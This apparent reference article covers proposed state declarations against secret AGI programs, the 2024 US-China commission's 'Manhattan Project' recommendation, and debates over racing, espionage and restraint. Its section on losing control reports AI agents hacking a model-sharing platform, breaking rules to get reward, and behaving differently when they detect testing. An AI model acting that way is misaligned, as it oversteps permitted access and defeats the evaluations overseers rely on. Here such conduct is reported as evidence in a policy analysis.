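# Declarations forgoing secret state programs to build artificial general intelligence

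## What a secret AGI program is and what a state would give up

A declaration forgoing a secret AGI program is a public statement by a state that it will not run a hidden, government-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any thinking work people can do. The statement might stand alone or come with disclosures, such as a list of the state's large AI data centers. The state would be giving up a modern version of the Manhattan Project, the classified American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Such a declaration is closer to arms control than to technology regulation, because its purpose is to reassure other governments, and a state could make it while leaving its companies free to build what they like.

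Such declarations have been proposed, but as of early December 2026 no state appears to have made one, so anyone drafting one has no earlier text to copy.

A crash program is a state-funded, state-directed effort to reach AGI as fast as possible. A government can run one publicly, as the United States did with its program to reach the Moon. A crash program becomes a secret AGI program when the state hides its existence, size or purpose. A state that signs a declaration against secret programs could therefore still run a crash program in public.

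### Terms a drafter needs

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as AI, so far hypothetical, that does at least as well as people on every or nearly every cognitive task, such as analyzing data, writing or programming, as distinct from physical work. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers to the report. The published list includes China but not the United States, so a drafter should not assume that the two main rivals share the definition. The definition also provides no test for whether a system has reached AGI, so two honest experts could disagree about a given system, and a government that wanted flexibility could claim that its project aimed at something slightly less.

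"Frontier AI" is easier to identify, though people disagree about it too. It usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects the rival definitions. Some compare a model with the most advanced ones in existence, as companies did in their safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Others add that the model could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and some governments set a legal threshold for the computing power used in training. Critics reject the term as hype that distracts from existing harms. The comparative definition is a problem for a declaration because a model at the frontier when a state signs may be ordinary two years later.

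The word "superintelligence" has become ambiguous in American usage. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the White House to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", as Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reported. Elsewhere the word still has its older meaning, which Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives as self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every domain. A promise to run no secret "superintelligence" program would cover all AI under the White House's usage, but only systems well beyond AGI under the older meaning.

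Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. Developers measure it in chips or in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP, the total number of calculations in a training run, from FLOPS, the number a machine performs each second. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the safety report, as cited by Inside Privacy.

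An outsider cannot tell from a FLOP total how big a building to look for, because a smaller site can reach the same total by running longer. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated peak. A site with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, running at a third of that peak, would perform 10^26 operations in about three days. A site a tenth of the size would need about a month.

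Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model without paying to train it.

A confidence-building measure, a term from diplomacy, is a step, usually voluntary, that states take to reduce mistrust by sharing information, giving notice or keeping in contact. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a University of California laboratory, describes such measures as formal or informal, and as unilateral, bilateral or multilateral. They help because states never have perfect information about each other's capabilities or intentions. A declaration fits this description, and one state could issue it alone without waiting for a treaty. But a bare promise carries little information, so most of the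 confidence would have to come from what the state discloses alongside it.

### Who builds frontier AI, and what a state program would change

Private companies do most AGI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where states were far more involved.

The companies work in very large and costly data centers. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates the size of such sites from satellite images and permits, covered 96 of them in late November 2026. Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most power for its computing equipment, at 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was second, at 946 megawatts, but had the most computing power, equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips. Including cooling and other overheads, the 96 sites had a total capacity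 of 19.6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI covers only sites that it knows about and chooses to include, so its list is no evidence that states have no hidden ones.

A state program would differ from a company's in its funding, command and secrecy. Companies raise money from investors and sell to customers, which gives them reasons to advertise their models and their building plans. A government can fund the work from its budget, parts of which may be classified. Officials, rather than executives, would choose the goal, the staff and the users of the finished model. An essay in Mint treats government control as the decisive difference between AI today and the atomic bomb, since the US government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. Because the work would be classified, staff would need security clearances, could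 not publish, and would risk prosecution if they described it to outsiders.

Real arrangements can fall between the two. Fortune (2025) reported that in early 2025 the Trump administration announced the Stargate Project, a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure. The plan was public, and the money was to come from private firms. Such political backing does not make a project a secret AGI program, but a classified contract might, even if a company owned the building and chips and employed the engineers. Ownership is therefore a poor test of whether a program is the state's, and it is better to look at who funds and commands it.

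It would also be unwise for a state to renounce every kind of involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. A declaration that barred security agencies from frontier laboratories altogether would make the laboratories' model weights easier to steal.

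### Existence, scale, purpose and content

"Secret" can refer to several different things, and a declaration has to name the ones it rules out.

A state can hide that a program exists. The standard example is Los Alamos, the New Mexico town where scientists designed the atomic bomb. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a town that appeared on no map and families who traveled there under code names. Someone who came across the town might still not have known what program it was part of.

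A government can disclose that an AI program exists and still hide its scale. The sites that Epoch AI covers range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, so a government that announced a national AI laboratory without giving figures could be describing a facility at either end of that range.

A data center's purpose is harder for outsiders to judge, because the same site can run experiments, train new models and serve existing ones to customers. A satellite image may show how much power and cooling a campus has, but not whether one hall of a commercial cloud site is training a model for an intelligence agency. Secret AGI work inside a publicly known facility is called covert use, and a list of buildings does not protect against it.

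A state may fairly keep a program's technical content secret, including the weights, training methods, code and details of the security system, since publishing it would hand the model to rivals and criminals. Other states don't need any of this to know that a program exists, how large it is and what it is for. A declaration is practical only because a state can reveal these facts and still protect the program.

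Facts about a program's scale cannot be fully separated from facts about its models. Training compute measures scale, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats it as a proxy for what a model may be able to do. A government that publishes the exact size of its training runs therefore also reveals something about its models. Drafters can reduce this problem by reporting ranges, though readers will then be somewhat less confident.

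### Civilian, declared, open

People who propose alternatives to a secret program tend to treat three separate commitments as one. The security publication Lawfare, for instance, warns against "secret, militarized, and highly centralized AGI development". A state could give up one of these features and keep the other two.

Under a promise to keep the work civilian, military and intelligence bodies would not direct frontier AI development, and its goals would be scientific, commercial or public. The state would not have to disclose anything. For example, a science ministry could train a frontier model for medical research at a university computing center and never announce the project. The work would be civilian, but by hiding the program the state would break any promise to declare its programs.

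A state that promises to declare its AGI programs agrees to tell others that they exist, where they are, roughly how large they are and what they are for. The programs can still be military. A defense ministry could keep this promise by announcing an AGI program, publishing its location, budget and number of chips, and saying that it wants the model for war planning. The same program would break a promise to keep AGI work civilian.

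A promise of openness lets outsiders see for themselves, through visits, monitoring equipment or exchanges of staff. But a state could admit foreign inspectors to its largest campus whenever they ask and leave a second campus off every list. Its declaration would then be false even though everything the inspectors saw was genuine. This may be the most dangerous of the combinations, because openness at one site makes the incomplete list more believable.

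A drafter should keep this sense of "open" clearly separate from "open-weight," which describes an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Releasing weights discloses technical content, which a declaration does not require, and does not show whether the same government is training a larger model elsewhere.

A text that forgoes secret AGI programs needs at least the promise to declare, because it is the only one of the three commitments that deals with secrecy directly. Openness affects whether anyone should believe that promise, and a civilian commitment affects how threatening the declared work looks.

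### What states have promised so far

The statements governments made in 2026 do not address secret AGI programs. The closest came out of the meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement restricts how armed forces use AI, so a state could comply with it fully while secretly building AGI. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. That account doesn't mention secret programs either.

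On the same day, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. The declaration has four points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, and does not mention AI.

The two governments have also opened a dialogue on AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the expected agenda is to exchange practices for testing models before release, keep human judgment in command, and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. These are ordinary confidence-building measures. A government can use an incident channel to report that something has gone wrong without disclosing what programs it has.

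Other declarations have less in common with a pledge to forgo secret AGI programs. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reported that in October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to speed up science with AI and widen researchers' access to computing. The White House accord of September, which Trump called "morally binding", is a voluntary agreement with the heads of AI companies about how those companies behave. The US government has also shown little interest in international oversight. Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying at a summit in New Delhi in February that "we totally reject global governance of AI". That position leaves room for a unilateral declaration, which creates no global body, but would be hard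 to reconcile with foreign inspections.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one way a larger agreement might begin. The US and Chinese heads of state would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, alongside early transparency measures. The paper presents this as a hypothetical scenario and does not recommend it.

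### The choices a drafter faces

Before drafting a declaration, a government must decide whether to forgo anything. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended the opposite, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Drafters need to know what the commission proposed and how good the arguments are for and against a state crash program. A government that still wants to make the promise must then choose among civilian, declared and open forms of AGI program, for which several proposals exist.

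The value of the promise depends on whether the state could have hidden a program. Earlier secret megaprojects offer evidence on this, as do the power, chips and construction that a frontier data center needs today. If hiding a program is nearly impossible, a state gives up little by promising not to run a secret one, and its rivals learn little from the promise. Rivals have little reason to believe the promise if hiding a program is easy and they have no way to check.

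The declaration has to specify which programs it covers, including classified contracts with private companies, and what the state will disclose about each. Every disclosure has to be checked for security risks, because a published list of sites would show adversaries where to attack or infiltrate, and the model weights must stay protected. The drafter has only partial control over how rival governments will interpret the promise, how anyone could verify it, and what happens when one of those governments suspects a breach.

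## The 2024 commission recommendation for an AGI Manhattan Project

In its annual report to Congress on November 19, 2024, the commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The recommendation was not binding and did not mention secrecy, and Congress does not appear to have followed it.

### The commission and its standing

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a legislative branch commission that Congress created in October 2000 through the following year's defense authorization act. Congress was then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and wanted someone to monitor China afterwards, according to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview with commissioner Michael Kuiken. The commission must report annually on how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security, and recommend laws and other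 action where it sees fit. The majority and minority leaders of the House and Senate choose its 12 members, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Should Streamline Spectrum Allocation, Congressional Report Says* (2026).

The commission cannot fund a program, sign contracts for one or give orders to a government department. Its recommendations have no legal force until Congress passes a law or the president acts. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, a trade law firm's summary of the 2024 report, notes that the government often does not act on them. Some are adopted, such as the second recommendation of 2024, which was to end the tariff exemption for imports worth less than $800. Congress voted in 2025 to repeal the exemption from 2027. Many others wanted that change too, so it is hard to know how much the commission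 contributed.

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations, and the AGI program is first among the ten that the commissioners considered most important. All 12 members, from both parties, voted for the report, but they voted on it as a whole, so the result does not show how many would have backed the AGI program by itself. Kuiken, a former Senate aide, seems to have originated the proposal. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he recalled what he told his colleagues when he "put this idea on the table".

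### What the commission asked Congress to do

In one paragraph and two bullet points, the commissioners recommended that Congress create and fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Their definition of AGI has two parts: the systems must at least match people in every kind of thinking, and they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

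Sources differ on the verb in that last phrase. The Washington Times (2024) and MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quoted the report as saying that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds. The commission's published executive summary and the full chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), have "surpass". The most likely explanation is that reporters worked from an early copy that the commission later corrected, so "surpass" is the better word to quote.

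A more serious problem is that the two halves of the definition set different standards. A system that matched an ordinary competent person at all intellectual work would meet the first. To meet the second, it would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best lawyer at law, which is closer to the older meaning of superintelligence. A declaration that borrowed this wording would not cover a system that did nearly all intellectual work as well as most professionals but did not surpass the sharpest minds at everything.

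In the first bullet point, the commission asks Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and associated funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies and others. US agencies mostly depend on funds that Congress approves a year at a time. A company deciding whether to build a data center over three or four years would take a risk if its main customer could promise money only until next September. With multiyear authority, an agency can commit to buying over several years, and the company can borrow and build based on that commitment.

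The second bullet point asks Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that lets the US government move its orders ahead of other customers'. Most rated military orders carry the lower rating, DO. A company generally has to accept a DO order and fill it before any conflicting unrated order. A DX order goes ahead of both. The Pentagon reserves DX for its most urgent programs, and the secretary or deputy secretary has to approve each one.

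Suppose a cloud company and a contractor for the AGI program both need 50,000 chips in March, and the American supplier has only 50,000. If the contractor's order were rated DX, the supplier would have to fill it first and the cloud company would wait. The supplier would also have to pass the rating on to its own parts suppliers, who would pass it on to theirs. The commissioners did not define the "ecosystem", which could include everything from chips and servers to the transformers that connect a data center to the grid.

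A DX rating binds companies in the United States, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes nearly all the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design, according to the commission's chapter. The US government could use a rating to take chips that Nvidia had ready to deliver, but not to make a factory in Taiwan change its schedule. A rating also provides no money. It only determines whose order a supplier fills first, although MeriTalk described it as giving AI programs top funding.

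A DX rating would also make a program harder to hide. Suppliers have to know that an order is rated to follow the rules, so many firms would learn that urgent government work was under way, even if none knew its purpose.

### What the text leaves open

The recommendation does not specify whether the program should be secret. The Manhattan Project was very large, urgent and hidden, and the commissioners did not state which of these features they wanted to copy. Kuiken described both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program to Axios as contracts with industry, which suggests that he was thinking mainly of how the government would buy the work. Apollo was public, so on this reading Congress could adopt the recommendation in full while the president signed a declaration against secret AGI programs. The recommendation would also permit a program classified from the start.

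Ownership is also unclear. The text specifies who would fund the program but not who would control it. "Acquiring" a capability could mean that the government buys access to a company's finished model, pays a company to train one for it, or owns the weights outright. Kuiken said that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He also said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, which suggests that he expected the state to control the result.

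The recommendation sets no budget or deadline. On the day of the release, Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission stressed partnerships between government and companies but gave no specific investment strategy. As one example of what a partnership might do, Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that it could speed up permits for data centers, since a shortage of energy infrastructure was holding back the training of large models. That would be a modest change to permitting rules and could happen without a crash program.

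The recommendation also contains no safety rules. It does not require tests before the program trains or uses a more capable model, or specify who could stop the work. When Axios asked how the commission had weighed the danger of people losing control of AGI, Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that the country would have to confront them. Critics and defenders of a crash program disagree about whether these safety questions can wait.

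### The evidence on China

Helberg, then also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". This claim is central to the case for a race, but the commission's published evidence does not establish it.

Much of the chapter's long discussion of Chinese AI describes an American lead. The chapter cites an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations in AI systems. In April 2024, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Chinese firms were at least two years behind their American peers in AI development. Chinese companies also struggled to get enough computing power, partly because of US export controls.

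The commissioners had better evidence that China was catching up and that the state was paying for much of the effort. By one estimate, state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 had passed $150 billion before a new fund raised another $47.5 billion. The government had put about $6.2 billion into a plan to build data centers in western China, where energy and land are cheap, and other investors had added more than $28.4 billion. By June 2024, some analysts thought two Chinese models roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on certain measures. China's share of the world's top 2 percent of AI researchers had grown from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 65 to 57 percent.

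None of this shows that China has a program to build AGI. According to the chapter, China's 2017 national AI plan aims for leadership in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. The chapter's review of chips, computing power, models and data gives no example of a state project to build AGI. The military evidence mostly concerns narrower tools. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 2,000 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020 and linked 119 directly to AI. Autonomous vehicles were the largest group, followed by intelligence and surveillance systems. Those contracts were unclassified and predate ChatGPT, so they would not reveal a secret program begun later.

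The chapter gives some reason to think that China could organize a crash program. It cites Project 596, the national effort that produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964, and later state research programs that helped produce a computer that was for a time the world's fastest. This is evidence of capacity, but it doesn't show that China has decided to race. The same chapter lists waste and poor management among the weaknesses of China's state-directed innovation, so it is slightly odd that the commissioners recommended a state program of their own.

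The journalist Garrison Lovely, writing in The Obsolete Newsletter, called the evidence "threadbare". That seems a fair description of the public case for a Chinese AGI race. The commissioners also received classified briefings and may have known more than they could publish, but the briefing topics they listed, such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese surveillance from above, do not include AGI.

Kuiken's own argument relies less on evidence of a Chinese program. He told Axios that Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. At a hearing on the report, which The Washington Times covered, he said the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first. Someone who reasons this way would support a race even without any sign of a Chinese program, since the program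 might just be well hidden. A bare promise from Beijing would be unlikely to change his mind.

### What happened to the recommendation

USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), submitted on November 18, 2025, had a different top recommendation. USCC's *Recommendations* describes it as legislation to establish a consolidated body for "economic statecraft", the use of economic tools such as export controls and sanctions in foreign policy. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* names offices that the new body would absorb, including those that now run export controls and financial sanctions.

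The public priorities described in ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* (2025) do not include an AGI program. But the second of the ten recommendations, on the race in AI and other technology, is in a classified annex, so readers without a security clearance cannot tell whether the commission dropped its AGI proposal, repeated it or replaced it with something more detailed.

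USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18, with Kuiken now the commission's vice chair. One chapter covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report's 30 recommendations, describes security reviews for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, new conditions on exports of advanced chips to China, and a "US Data Initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages data. It does not mention an AGI program. The summary may be incomplete, but a renewed call for a Manhattan Project would be a strange omission.

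Congress has treated AGI in defense law as something to prepare for. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the secretary of defense to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. Its work includes studying which technologies might lead to AGI and what the armed forces should do about them. The committee is a planning body, much less than the crash program the commission wanted. An authorization act also usually only permits spending, and Congress provides the money in separate appropriations acts.

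By November 2026 the argument in Congress was about chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties to put tighter export controls into the year-end defense bill. Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers and were promising investigations of AI companies, so the next Congress may have different priorities again.

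There is no public sign that Congress established or funded the program the commission recommended. The Genesis Mission, a separate federal effort to speed up science with AI, began with a presidential order. But parts of the US defense and intelligence budgets are classified, so the public cannot be sure that no money has gone to a secret AGI program, and neither could a foreign government.

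## Arguments for and against a state crash program

The most detailed cases for a state AGI program come from outside the commission. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, five months before the commission reported. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, published their case in April 2025, after spending a year on it and interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and researchers at the leading AI companies.

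### Theft, speed and command

*IV. The Project*, the chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* on a government program, is more a forecast than a proposal. He expected officials in Washington to become frightened around 2026 or 2027 and a government AGI project to be running by 2027 or 2028. He thought the state might work with the companies as the Pentagon works with Boeing and would not have to nationalize them. The leading laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers might move to a secure site.

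Aschenbrenner's most persuasive argument concerns theft. He doubts that any private company could withstand a full Chinese espionage effort, because only a state can provide the vetting, monitoring and physical protection it would need. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) develops the argument in detail. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Security professionals told them that when an American company gets close to superintelligence, Chinese spies might notice, copy what they need, and quietly sabotage the company's remaining work while Chinese firms finish the job. If that is right, the United States has no real lead until its laboratories are secure, and faster American research helps China too.

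Much of the evidence for this is anonymous testimony, and the published copy of the Gladstone study has many redactions. The public cases it cites, such as a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, show that theft happens but not that every laboratory leaks. The theft argument also supports guarding companies' model weights, which a government can do without starting a crash program or joining a race. Harris and Harris want strong security around the existing laboratories even if the country never starts a national project.

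The argument for speed is that a lead gives a country time for safety work. A country well ahead of its rivals could delay a training run by three months to check whether its next model was safe, but a country barely ahead might not risk the delay. A state could build a large lead by gathering chips, money and scientists in one place. Harris and Harris doubt that faster American work would be enough, so they also want the government to slow China down, including through offensive operations.

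Aschenbrenner argues that a company's chief executive should not control superintelligence, because it would at first be the most powerful of all weapons, and no country lets a chief executive control its nuclear arsenal. He adds that constitutions, courts and military law have restrained governments for centuries, while the special boards that AI companies set up to restrain themselves failed their first test. Harris and Harris accept that a government project could also go wrong. They want checks in place before the project has anything dangerous to control. These include a rule that several people must approve major decisions and a right for researchers to speak directly to overseers.

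By late 2026 Aschenbrenner's forecast was about half right. The US government has embraced the idea of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's statement from September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has mostly tried to win by removing regulations on companies, and there is no public sign of a state AGI project. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong. He also has a financial stake in AGI, having founded an investment firm focused on it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

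### Too fast or too hidden

People can object to a crash program because it would move too fast or because it would be secret, and a declaration against secret programs addresses only the second objection. The United States could still announce a $500 billion program to reach AGI by 2029, as long as it published the program's sites, budget and purpose. But the declaration would forbid an intelligence agency from training models in an unlisted building, even if the agency had a modest budget and stopped for months of safety tests after each model.

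Most of the well-known objections to a crash program concern its speed. A government that finds them convincing would need to promise more than openness, such as limits on what it builds or how quickly.

### Is China racing?

Garrison Lovely called the commission's evidence of a Chinese race threadbare. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he notes that China's 2017 AI plan set a 2030 target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $190 billion in 2024 dollars by his estimate. An ordinary market forecast put the industry at $155 billion by then. The target therefore looks like industrial policy, since a government that expected AGI by 2030 would presumably have expected far more growth.

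Lovely compares the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Better intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The comparison is relevant to declarations because Soviet secrecy had made the false claim hard to disprove, and other countries can overestimate a rival's programs when it hides them.

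In a comment that Lovely reprinted in full, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on technology, replied that "there is no Chinese Manhattan Project." Gwern was summarizing what Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk, reported after meeting investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. He said research in China tended to be safe and incremental, though scientists there could do excellent follow-up work once the government set a clear target. The people he met were confident that China could let the Americans go first, catch up a few years later and make most of the money.

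Gwern then asked what the United States would do after winning. If it reached AGI a year before China, every other country would know that AGI was possible and would have strong reasons to build or steal it. The United States could spend that year hacking Chinese laboratories, threatening air strikes, selling China a license, or enjoying the economic growth until rival systems arrived. Gwern thought racing was pointless unless the winner had chosen one of these options and was prepared to carry it out.

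Aschenbrenner had already given a partial answer. The winner would use its lead to build defenses against new weapons, and would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. He modeled this offer on the bargain behind the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. The plan would work only if China accepted permanent second place, and Aschenbrenner gives little reason to think it would.

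The evidence that China is racing has become slightly stronger since 2024. Harris and Harris point to a Chinese plan, announced in January 2025, to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. They value it at $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, but it is worth about half that at the exchange rate they cite. They also note reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's best publicly available one on many tests, so Hsu's view that China is content to follow years behind now seems out of date.

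The investment plan, however, came within days of the American Stargate announcement, so it may have been a reaction to the United States rather than part of a long-standing race. The passport rule suggests that officials thought DeepSeek had secrets worth keeping, just as the US government might think OpenAI does. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Events have therefore provided much stronger evidence that China could race than that it has decided to.

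### What a government would add

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, objected that the commission had not explained what a state would contribute. He doubted that AGI would resemble a bomb. He suggested it might be more like electricity, which every modern army needs but nobody thinks of as a weapon, and that a Manhattan Project for electricity would make little sense. He also asked who would choose between the companies' rival technical approaches, whether their many foreign employees could take part, and how the government could merge firms that it was investigating under competition law.

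Ball was unsure that the United States would win a race between governments. He quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who believed that China could build a gigawatt data center in about six months and put a million chips in it. Patel also believed that China had not yet tried to concentrate its resources that way. American companies had no site of that size at the time. If a US program led China to organize its own, the United States would have turned the competition into one between governments, in which China may be stronger.

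Harris and Harris have a reasonable answer to Ball's question about what the government adds, though it gives up much of the crash program. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they interviewed, including some in government, thought officials would be bad at running frontier AI work from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore have companies build the AI, while the state supervised and paid for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund. These additions are mostly safeguards, which would make a program safer and harder to steal from but might well make it slower.

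Private spending has since weakened the argument that only a government can pay for AGI. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of US economic output at its peak, equal to about $100 billion a year today. Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, mostly for AI. Ball doubted that anyone would need gigawatt data centers, which looks too skeptical now that Amazon's Indiana site exceeds a gigawatt. But companies paid for it without a crash program, which supports his larger point.

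### The danger of losing control

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, objects to the goal of building AGI. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he calls an AGI race "a suicide race". A system better than people at all thinking work would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself. He argues that nobody knows how to control such a system and that competitors would have no time to find out, so the AI would win the race. He wants the United States to build "Tool AI" instead, powerful systems for science, industry and defense that stop short of general intelligence.

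Tegmark overstates how far experts agree. Rendall and colleagues share his worry but cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI systems seeking power pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. Supporters of a state program can also share many of Tegmark's fears. Harris and Harris warn that superintelligence may be uncontrollable and want the United States to keep the option of not building it. They think a large lead makes stopping possible.

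It is doubtful that a leading country would stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the choice to one faced by Manhattan Project physicists, who feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Officials who believed that China was about to win might accept a risk above 10 percent, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The fear that made a government seek a lead may also keep it from using the time gained for safety.

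Tegmark's concern looks stronger in 2026 than it did when he wrote. Rendall and colleagues cite official and independent reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that year. They treat the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. They also note that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. This is a problem for a state program because its officials would rely on similar tests to decide whether to continue.

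The incident doesn't settle who should be in charge, since it happened at a private company. Aschenbrenner could fairly cite it as proof that companies cannot manage the danger alone. In Tegmark's view, a government that published its budget and let inspectors into its data centers would still be running a suicide race if it built AGI.

### Whether racing defeats itself

In Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, the critics grant the racers' assumptions and try to show that they lead to the opposite conclusion. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman write about superintelligence rather than AGI, because it offers the clearest case for a decisive military advantage. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

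1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
2. States act rationally, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean.
3. A state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence will therefore regard the project as a threat to its survival, and may attack it or steal from it.
4. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved very quickly, since rivals could keep up with slow progress. Fast progress is also when people are most likely to lose control.
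5. If the state keeps control, the few people in command gain the same advantage over their own country that the country gains over others.
6. Both sides would therefore do better if neither raced, and each should race only if it expects the other to.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a country to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. The country might hide its progress, which they think unlikely for a project of that size. Or its rivals might hold off because they expect to win themselves, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety. Better security would stop spies from stealing the work and erasing the country's lead, but it would also make an attack more tempting.

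Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. They illustrate it with points. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but only this order fits their explanation.)

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* points, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. On these numbers, holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent, so a state needs little confidence in its rival to justify restraint.

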